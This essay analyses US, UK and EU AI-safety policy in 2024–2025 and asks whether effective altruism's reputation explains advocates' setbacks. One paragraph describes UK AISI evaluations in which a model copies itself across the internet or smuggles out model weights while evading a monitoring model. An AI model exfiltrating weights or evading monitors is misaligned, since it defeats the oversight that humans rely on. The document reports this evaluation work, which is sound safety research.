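The simplest explanation involving reputation is that the stigma had faded by 2025. The change of sponsors supports this a little. The Center for AI Safety, which had attracted most of the attacks on EA ties, did not return as a sponsor for SB 53. Wiener or his allies might have considered it a liability, though organisations also drop out of campaigns because their priorities change. But the other two sponsors did return, and EA had not become respectable. The Washington Examiner was still using the movement's name as an accusation in 2025, and opponents could easily have found EA ties among SB 53's supporters.

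There is much better evidence that SB 53 succeeded because it required less. It omitted SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its audits, and kept the parts that Lofgren and Eshoo had said they could support. Even the largest companies had shown little interest in fighting some of those parts. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about whistleblower protection in their long letters against SB 1047.

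Ball's reaction to the veto also supports this explanation. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency requirements, and predicted that serious work on any of them would produce "something sensible". Ball had emphasized the bill's EA ties more than any other writer, yet within weeks he was willing to negotiate with the same people over a narrower bill, so his hostility evidently depended on what they were asking for.

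The expert report also helped Newsom sign an AI safety law without appearing to reverse himself, because he had demanded evidence and academics he had chosen supplied it. The trade association Chamber of Progress repeated one of his arguments from 2024, that the law should be based on models' capabilities and uses instead of the cost of computing, but this time it did not persuade him. The report may also have protected him from donors, who could not easily dismiss the academics as enemies of the industry.

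The effect of the report is hard to separate from the effect of the stigma. A report by respected academics would have been equally useful to Newsom whether he was uneasy about a bill that came from effective altruists or worried only about the quality of the evidence or the reaction of investors. No public document from 2024 shows Newsom or an adviser objecting to the bill's sponsors.

Companies may also have accepted SB 53 because they feared the alternative. After the veto, some of SB 1047's supporters warned that the next bill would be harsher and would come from unions and other critics of the technology industry. That fear could explain why some companies were less openly hostile. But their trade associations opposed SB 53 to the end, and a company might also have stayed quiet because publishing a safety plan takes little effort. The leading developers had already promised to publish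 one voluntarily.

The federal government's retreat from AI safety probably did more to help SB 53 pass. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he could point to Biden's executive order and to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing, and Lofgren could argue that regulation belonged to the federal government. By September 2025 Trump had revoked the order, and Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In his signing message, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a model for the country "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". For a Democrat with national ambitions, signing an AI safety law had become a way of opposing Trump. But federal inaction was not new, as Wiener had also cited Congress's failure to regulate technology in 2024, and Newsom still vetoed his bill.

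So much changed in the year between the two bills that comparing them cannot show how much each cause contributed. But SB 53 shows that an AI safety bill with EA-linked support could become law in the state where the movement was best known and had its most determined opponents. The best-supported explanation is that SB 53 was a weaker bill, though the expert report and the change in Washington probably also helped. If EA's reputation mattered, it was mostly in 2024, when it added to an opposition that was already strong enough to win.

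### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act repeated California's bargain within a single bill. Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, co-wrote it. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same amounts for a model costing $100 million.

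Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December, but only after legislators agreed to drop the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replace much of the text with language modelled on SB 53. The revised law still went further than California's in some ways. It created an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), gave companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

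Hochul's changes weaken the idea that SB 1047 failed because of its notorious sponsors, since she removed the same kind of provision from a bill written by different authors. She could also use SB 53, already signed in California, as a template and argue for consistent rules across two large states. SB 53 had been a modest gain for advocates in California, where the alternative was no law, but in New York it gave the governor a standard to which she could reduce a stronger bill.

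Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, resembles the laws in California and New York but also requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits had been one of SB 1047's main proposed requirements. California and New York already required companies to publish safety plans, so requiring an outsider to check whether companies followed them was a smaller step than it had been in 2024.

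### Recovery or a lower price?

The 2025 laws look more like a compromise than a recovery of lost influence. Advocates got disclosure, incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers, but gave up the power to stop a dangerous model before its release, which had been the most important part of both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. Legislators had been willing to pass the stronger bills all along, and the governors decided how much of them became law. The change from a failure in 2024 to two successes in 2025 therefore doesn't by itself show that AI safety gained influence.

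In Illinois, advocates regained the audits within two years of the veto, though they have not regained the ban on dangerous releases or the shutdown requirement. It is hard to explain both the original concessions and the return of audits by EA's reputation, because nothing suggests that the movement became more popular with legislators in between. Ordinary bargaining explains both more easily. Governors rejected burdensome duties that a powerful industry opposed, and a later legislature built on the lighter ones that other states had already adopted.

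## What did AI safety lose in 2025, and what did it keep?

While California was working on SB 53, the American and British governments, which had done the most for AI safety in 2023, were backing away from the subject. In the first half of 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, a summit in Paris dealt with investment rather than catastrophe, which had been the subject at Bletchley, and both countries removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Some of these changes ended legal duties or areas of work. Others changed little except the vocabulary, so they did not amount to much loss of influence.

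### The end of Biden's executive order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but he did not single it out. The order he used, the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), opens with complaints about inflationary policies, diversity programmes and open borders. It cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by the count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Biden's order of 14 January on building AI infrastructure stayed in force until July, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

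Three days later, Trump gave reasons specific to AI in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and White House advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. His complaint about social agendas fits the civil rights parts of Biden's order much better than its tests for biological weapons, but he had revoked both.

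The main loss for AI safety advocates was the requirement that developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No other federal rule required them to tell the government about their models' dangerous capabilities. Companies had barely begun to comply, because the Commerce Department had only proposed its detailed rule, which called for quarterly reports, in September 2024 and had not finished it when Biden left office. The requirement was easy to remove because Congress had never put it into law.

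The American AI Safety Institute survived the revocation (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*).

### From Bletchley to Paris

After Bletchley and a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the next big summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Bletchley had admitted about 100 people. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion in investment commitments. France had therefore shifted the summit's focus away from safety before any American spoke.

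JD Vance, the US vice president, went further, telling the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025)). Most of his 15-minute speech was about American leadership, European regulation, political bias in AI systems and jobs. His most specific argument against safety rules was that established companies ask for them to protect their own position. He did not mention effective altruism. Near the end he added that he was not saying all concerns about safety "go out the window".

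The summit's declaration was arguably a bigger setback than the speech, because 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed it. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, "safe" appears mainly in lists of desirable qualities, next to words such as "inclusive" and "ethical". In one short paragraph, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they specifically promised to keep addressing were risks to "information integrity". They wrote nothing about catastrophe or loss of control, although many of them, including China, had endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm 15 months earlier.

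The American and British refusals to sign do not clearly count as a further loss, because neither government is known to have objected to the lines on safety. The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, though CSIS reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain's stated reason was closer to a request for more on safety than for less. A spokesperson said the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and a minister repeated this in a letter to a fellow peer that July (Twycross, 2025).

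The British explanation may have been partly diplomatic cover. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to see what the government disagreed with, though Downing Street denied following Washington. But a signature would not have been a victory for AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

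Work on AI safety continued below the level of heads of government. Some of the roughly 100 side events dealt with loss of human control, and Bengio's first International AI Safety Report had come out shortly before the summit. CSIS found that many of the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul had kept them, though none presented its safety framework in Paris. Advocates had lost the attention of heads of government, which they had held only since 2023.

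### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February, three days after the summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The table compares the mandate in the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) with two later documents: the government's announcement of the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and the institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025).

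| Subject | Old mandate, 2023 | After the renaming, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | One of four priorities | Kept, and now first in the announcement |
| Bias and discrimination | Included under "societal impacts" | Dropped |
| Manipulation and wider effects on society | Included under "societal impacts" | Kept in the research agenda |
| Strength of developers' safeguards | One of four priorities | Kept |
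| Loss of control | One of four priorities | Missing from the announcement, kept in the research agenda |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not listed | Added, with a new team working with the Home Office |
| Power over the release of models | None | None |

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and told the House of Commons that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). That was not quite true. In 2023 the government had promised to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely (the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*), and the work on social harms has since shrunk.

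Britain appears to have kept the advocates' central concern, although someone who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that it had abandoned that too. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not just from people misusing them. He cited Bengio's report and said the government could not ignore the possibility.

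The research agenda is better evidence than the letter because it describes work already under way. One team was studying whether AI systems could escape human control and cause catastrophic harm, and had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model had to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. Another team worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In a forum post about UK AISI's plans, it wrote that no known technical safeguard would remain reliable beyond human-level AI.

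By 2025 British ministers had stopped sounding like AI safety advocates, though they were still paying for the research that the advocates wanted. In 2023 the minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, had introduced the institute by quoting a mathematician's remark that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." In 2025 Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", then added that AI's benefits depended on mitigating its risks, according to the UK Government's *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

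### Cuts and a new name in Washington

The American institute seemed to be in more danger. On 19 February 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, was about to dismiss all its probationary employees and that the institute was "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number of dismissals at up to about 500, but said officials had not made a final decision. The institute was unusually exposed because it was so new. Probation typically lasts a year, and Meyer noted that most of the institute's staff were still on probation.

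In early March NIST dismissed 73 people, about 15% of the number feared. None were technical staff, and 42 worked in the offices that run subsidies for semiconductor factories, according to Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025). An employee told GovExec, a news site about the federal government, that the semiconductor programme had lost two-thirds of its staff, as quoted in Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). Most of the people dismissed therefore did not test AI models, and the end of the institute that many articles described did not happen.

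On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new mandate below comes from the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The old one comes from the department's November 2023 announcement, Biden's order and the institute's activities in 2024.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
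|---|---|---|
| Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Kept, limited to "demonstrable risks" |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept, still voluntary |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Voluntary standards, mostly on security |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Models that evade human control | Part of the order's definition of dangerous models | Not mentioned |
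| Foreign AI systems | Not a stated priority | Added, including a search for hidden "backdoors" |
| Work with other countries | Helped found a network of safety institutes | Guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad |

Lutnick complained that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations", and he promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. That evening he described the centre as a place where people go "voluntarily", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). But the old institute was also voluntary and could never stop a company from releasing anything. Lutnick also promised to hold AI systems to national security standards, and Carvao (2025) found his language somewhat contradictory.

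Observers disagreed about whether the institute still existed. Washington AI Network wrote that Trump was closing it. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The group wanted the centre to survive, so it had reason to describe the change that way to a Republican administration, but the centre's list of duties mostly supports the description.

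The American change was still greater than the British one. Britain kept loss of control in its research programme, whereas the American mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. The American body had been helping other governments build safety institutes, but its new duty to resist foreign regulation made it a potential opponent of their laws.

### Testing and talk of superintelligence

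On 23 July, the administration published the action plan that Trump had ordered. The plan concentrated on deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). But it also included measures that AI safety advocates had wanted for years. It gave the renamed centre a leading role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It called for research into how models work and how to control them, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

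The plan did not require companies to submit their models, so it did not replace what Trump had revoked in January. It also directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidelines on AI risk. The plan kept work on catastrophic misuse but dropped work on social harms, as had happened at the two institutes. Civil rights groups had no connection to FTX or to OpenAI's board, yet on paper their share of the federal AI agenda shrank more than the AI safety advocates' share did. If effective altruism's reputation alone explained what happened in 2025, the safety advocates' share should have shrunk more.

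Members of Congress, meanwhile, were talking about advanced AI more boldly than in 2023. The June 2025 forum post *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* describes a hearing of the House committee on competition with China. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate AI turning against humanity and said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks). A Republican, Nathaniel Moran, warned about AI that automates AI research, especially if China achieved it first.

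The post was written to persuade other advocates to be more direct, so its examples were naturally chosen to be striking, and announcing a bill takes a legislator little effort. Still, politicians avoid ideas that embarrass them. Two years earlier, Akash had seldom stressed loss of control in meetings with congressional staff, but now a senior Democrat was raising it in public with no apparent fear of ridicule.

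### The fight over state laws

The most serious threat to AI safety in 2025 was a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, who had investigated the EA network the year before, led the effort to pass a version in the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money. If he had succeeded, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would probably have been unenforceable or too expensive for the states to keep.

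On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. He had agreed a five-year compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, but she abandoned it the night before the vote. Blackburn worried about children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. State attorneys general and about 260 state legislators, from both parties, had also objected to losing their powers.

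AI safety groups also campaigned against the moratorium, but the vote is only modest evidence of their influence, because they were defending the status quo and the moratorium might have failed even without them. The vote still had large consequences, and California enacted SB 53 less than three months later.

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. He told the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws within 90 days and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

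A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on judges and on Congress, which had just twice refused to do what he wanted. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was the only one the order criticised by name. But the order also directed officials to look for state laws that force AI developers to disclose information in ways that might violate their freedom of speech. That could include SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure requirements.

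New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month anyway, and SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. Illinois went further than either law that summer, despite the order. The order may still have discouraged legislators from introducing bills in poorer states, which can less easily afford a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

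## What else could explain the losses of 2025?

Four other changes could have caused the setbacks of 2025 even without FTX or OpenAI's board: a new president, a surge of lobbying by the AI industry, rivalry with China, and a turn towards economic growth in countries that had never had a controversy about effective altruism (EA). These changes overlap, but they began at different times and would have hurt different causes besides AI safety. The timing of the setbacks and comparisons with those other causes can therefore partly separate their effects.

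### A promise made in 2023

In December 2023, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel the executive order on AI that Biden had signed little more than a month earlier. He gave censorship as his reason, although the promise came late enough to be an effect of either scandal, since OpenAI's board had fired Altman about two weeks before. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had used AI to censor political speech, and he promised to ban the practice "on day one".

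The Republican Party (2024) made the promise official in its platform of 8 July, which called the order "dangerous" and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The pledge comes directly after one to end the Democrats' "Crypto crackdown". If the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had worried the platform's drafters, it should have made them wary of cryptocurrency before AI safety.

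The phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" fits some parts of Biden's order better than others. Defense One (2024) reported that by that month the order had led to a rule against AI discrimination in health programmes and to safeguards for AI in government benefits. Kamala Harris had also presented the order abroad mainly as protection against present-day harms. Speaking in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, she asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old man off his health plan is not "existential for him". In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, the free-market policy analyst Adam Thierer objected to the procedure, calling the pledge a backlash against making AI law "by executive decree".

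Investors objected to the part of the order that AI safety advocates cared about most. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, criticised the extra scrutiny of models above a computing threshold, according to Fortune (2024). He said he worried that America would hold itself back while China pressed ahead. His partner Ben Horowitz read the platform's pledge aloud on their podcast, called it "a good plan" and said he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. JD Vance told a Senate hearing that month that hasty rules would entrench the largest technology companies. Trump picked him as his running mate days later.

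The election almost completely explains the loss of the reporting duties for AI developers. Trump had promised for over a year to revoke the whole executive order that imposed them, and he did so on his first day. Harris had promoted the order and would have had little reason to revoke it. The change of president also hurt AI policy work that had nothing to do with EA. In December 2024, a House task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu published a 255-page report. Republican leaders did not renew the task force, and a senior Republican aide later called its work somewhat outdated because the administration had changed.

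### Lobbyists in Congress

Support for AI safety in Congress had started to weaken before the election. In May 2024 Brendan Bordelon, who had written Politico's series on EA money the previous autumn, reported that a new wave of lobbyists had gained the upper hand. IBM and Meta led the loosely coordinated campaign, joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The lobbyists argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a danger to humanity, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* quotes Politico's estimate that companies were spending "tens of millions of dollars" on the effort.

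Lieu is the clearest example of a legislator who changed his mind. In 2023 he said that frontier models left him "freaked out" and called for regulation. A year later he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on them. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Obernolte called licences for frontier models "the wrong path". He said that his colleagues had become more realistic about AI and that its dangers did not include "an army of evil robots". He still supported some government work on AI safety, having asked for $10 million for the AI Safety Institute that February. By October 2025, however, he had pushed for a moratorium on state AI laws and was launching a coalition to give AI start-ups more access to Washington, according to Axios' *AI startups find a D.C. advocate in Obernolte* (2025).

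The number of lobbyists working on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022, then nearly tripled in three years. The counts below come from *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI rules.

| Year | Lobbyists working on AI | Change from previous year | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | +5% | 11% |
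| 2023 | 2,210 | +66% | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | +40% | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | +15% | 26% |

The number of clients rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025. Companies and their trade associations did 82% of the hiring in 2025. Unions, universities and advocacy groups did the rest, and AI safety groups were only a small part of that. But these figures measure interest in AI more than opposition to safety rules, because Tanglis and O'Grady counted anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or driverless vehicles even once in a year. A hospital's lobbyist asking for grants to buy AI software would count as much as one trying to defeat a safety bill.

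Lobbying spending also grew. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, out of nearly $300 million since the start of 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. These figures include fees for other subjects listed on the same forms but exclude spending on companies' own staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere together increased their lobbying spending from $610,000 in 2023 to $2.71 million in 2024, according to *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* found that the chipmaker Nvidia increased its spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.95 million in 2025, and that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025.

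AI safety groups spent far less on lobbying. The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that lobbied Congress about catastrophic risks, reported spending $483,720 between December 2023 and early 2025, according to Legis1. Meta spent more than that in an average week of 2025, though its lobbying also covered issues other than AI. Coefficient Giving alone gave AI safety roughly $400 million in 2025, but much of that money paid for research, and American law limits how much charities may lobby.

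Not all of the industry's money was spent opposing AI safety. Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI laws and endorsed SB 53 in 2025. Its lobbying spending rose by more than 330% that year, to $3.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

Lobbying explains inaction in Congress better than it explains the reversals of 2025. In *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press article published by ABC News, legislators and lobbyists judged the industry's campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI was advancing. That is weak evidence, since most bills fail anyway. But if lobbyists helped stop Congress from writing Biden's reporting requirements into law, they made it possible for Trump to remove those requirements without Congress.

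The timing of the industry's lobbying fits the losses less well than one might expect. The number of AI lobbyists grew fastest in 2023, the year AI safety advocates gained most, and in 2025, with more lobbyists than ever, the industry failed twice to get Congress to block state laws. The industry's gifts to Trump's new administration also can't explain his pledge to revoke Biden's order, which he made at the rally in Iowa. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) dates the start of the industry's heavy political spending to late 2024, a year after that rally. The gifts could still have influenced what the administration did later.

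### China and DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Anyone could download the model, and it roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek also reported unusually low training costs. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

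R1 therefore came too late to cause the revocation, and probably too late to cause Trump's order of 23 January against barriers to AI innovation, since most people in Washington noticed R1 only when share prices fell four days later. It could have influenced everything after that, starting with the Paris summit in February. R1 made it easier to argue that any delay caused by safety rules would let China catch up. It also gave critics of computing thresholds a new example, because DeepSeek had used far fewer than 10^26 operations to train it and was beyond the reach of American law.

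The argument about China was older than R1. Andreessen and the lobbyists of 2024 had already used it, and so had Ted Cruz. In his November 2024 letter about the Centre for the Governance of AI, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz warned that tying American AI policy to foreign agendas would put the country behind China. DeepSeek mostly gave people who already opposed AI regulation a vivid example.

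Fear of China also does not fully explain the Trump administration's policies. The administration approved sales of sophisticated AI chips to China, as Bloomberg Government noted, although a government afraid of losing a race would be reluctant to sell its rival better equipment. At least some officials, then, treated China as a reason to avoid rules that American companies disliked but not as a reason to restrict those companies' sales.

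Rivalry with China also sometimes helped AI safety. Because of it, the renamed American institute gained the task of examining foreign models, and Republicans such as Nathaniel Moran could discuss AI that automates AI research without sounding like effective altruists.

### Governments that wanted growth

The European Commission also moved toward easing AI regulation in the same months, though EA had never been an issue in Brussels as it was in Washington. *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, compares the Commission's 2025 plan for AI with the AI Act, the broad law the EU had adopted a year earlier. The Commission had presented the AI Act as a way to protect fundamental rights. In the new 25-page plan, the word "innovation" appears 62 times, and the Commission mentions rights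 only in connection with the act, which it now wanted to simplify.

The Commission also dropped a directive that would have helped people harmed by AI to sue, and a proposal against misleading environmental claims by companies. A general wish to lighten the burden on business explains both decisions, while a scandal in the AI safety movement cannot explain why the Commission gave up rules on environmental claims. France's use of the Paris summit to attract investment fits the same pattern.

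Europe is an imperfect comparison, though. AlgoSoc attributes the change partly to relentless pressure from the Trump administration and large technology companies, and partly to a European technology lobby and to France and Germany, which wanted rules that were friendlier to business. If the scandals had turned the US government against AI regulation and it had then put pressure on the EU, the scandals would have affected both places. But the French and German governments had their own companies to protect, so American pressure was probably not the only cause.

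### Causes with no link to FTX

If EA's reputation caused the losses of 2025, AI safety should have lost more ground than causes that had no ties to Bankman-Fried or OpenAI's board. Efforts against climate change, online misinformation and discrimination by AI had no such ties and also depended on government action.

Work on AI discrimination lost at least as much as AI safety did, and Trump attacked it more openly. He denounced "social agendas" in January and attacked Colorado's discrimination law in December. According to Fortune (2025), he also ordered the revision of a rule requiring agencies to show that their AI tools do not harm the public. Experts had expected the new administration to pay less attention to discrimination and more to cybersecurity, according to Government Technology.

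Efforts against misinformation did no better. On his first day Trump signed an order against "federal censorship", aimed at officials who had urged social media companies to remove posts. Nothing in these efforts was comparable to the testing of frontier models, which the administration kept and even expanded in some areas.

Climate policy probably suffered most. The Republican platform had promised to end the "Socialist Green New Deal" and to cancel rules favouring electric vehicles. On 20 January Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. That day he also revoked Biden orders on subjects ranging from pandemic relief to climate change, according to Capacity Media's *Trump revokes Biden AI rules in favour of 'free speech' development*.

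AI safety therefore lost no more than these three causes, and arguably less. A difference-in-differences calculation would put the effect of the scandals at about zero. But the calculation assumes that all four causes would have fared equally badly without the scandals, and there is good reason to doubt that. Republicans had opposed climate rules and content moderation for years, whereas AI safety had significant Republican support in 2023 and 2024. Mitt Romney said witnesses had frightened him about AI, and Todd Young and Mike Rounds asked for money for the AI Safety Institute. A cause that both parties supported should have survived a change of president better than climate policy did, so the scandals could have done harm that this comparison misses.

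Protecting children online is a better comparison, because the cause had support from both parties and no link to FTX, and it did well in 2025. In May Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including ones made with AI. His December order against state AI laws called for a federal law that would preserve states' child safety rules, but it included no such exception for AI safety laws. Issue One still counts efforts to protect children among those the order blocks.

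This comparison supports the damage claim better than any of the others, but child safety would probably have done better than AI safety in 2025 even if Bankman-Fried had not committed fraud. Children have already been harmed online, and their parents vote, while AI safety advocates were asking politicians to prevent a catastrophe that had not happened and that many experts doubted.

AI safety's association with the Biden administration also damaged its reputation and contributed to its losses. In his November 2024 letter, Cruz wrote that people who warned about AI "safety" meant disinformation, bias and harm to the environment. He cited the interim version of Yoshua Bengio's international report as his source, though it also covers biological weapons and loss of control. Cruz treated AI safety as part of a progressive programme that Republicans already rejected. This association hurt the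 advocates, but neither scandal caused it. Biden had put safety and civil rights in the same executive order, and Harris had said publicly that they belonged together.

### Advisers and receptive legislators

People who think reputational damage reduced AI safety's influence could accept all of this and still argue that the damage acted indirectly. The scandals may have influenced Trump's choice of advisers, or made officials more willing to believe what the industry told them.

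The best evidence for this comes from David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement who had traced much of its money to a few EA donors, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. StationLM's *David Sacks on AI, Crypto, and America's Technology Future*, a machine-written summary of an interview with Sacks, includes the claim that Bankman-Fried's fraud led effective altruists to switch from pandemics to AI. The claim is false, since Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to AI risks by late 2022, but it suggests that people close to the president were using FTX to explain the origin of concern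 about AI.

However, Sacks made the remarks Roytburg reported in November 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order, the institute had changed its name and the Senate had rejected the first moratorium. In the spring of 2025, when Sacks attacked "Effective Altruist" billionaires, he accused them of funding left-wing causes and hating Trump. In March 2026 he complained that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). His main grievance seems to have been partisan. He also had a financial reason to oppose regulation because, by Issue One's count, he and his firm still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies.

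Trump's choice of advisers does not look like a reaction to EA either. At the start of 2025 his most powerful adviser from the technology industry was Elon Musk, who had signed the letter calling for a pause in AI training and had supported SB 1047. Musk's fear of AI did not keep him out of the White House, and Trump revoked Biden's order even with him there. Like Andreessen and Horowitz, Musk had endorsed Trump by July 2024. Horowitz's firm kept its access. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the firm's chief lobbyist was regularly the first outsider senior White House officials called about AI policy. Moskovitz, however, had given heavily to Democrats since 2016, so a movement that relied on his money would have had trouble reaching Trump even if its reputation had been undamaged.

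The argument about receptive officials is more plausible, but it fits Congress in early 2024 better than the White House in 2025. Legislators began to doubt the case for strict rules within about six months of Altman's firing and Politico's articles on EA money, which is roughly when one would expect reputational damage to take effect. A senator who had just read that billionaires with odd beliefs were paying for AI policy research may have been more willing to listen to IBM.

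But the legislators who spoke to Politico gave other reasons. Lieu said he couldn't write a law until he knew "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop." Young said that the more people learned about the models, the more comfortable they became with the steps the government had already taken. Both could have been hiding their discomfort with effective altruists, though Young's office had hosted a Horizon fellow. More likely, the advocates had not yet given Lieu a concrete enough answer, and lobbyists had spent months giving him and his colleagues a reason not to wait for one.

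## Did fear of bad publicity make funders and advocates do less?

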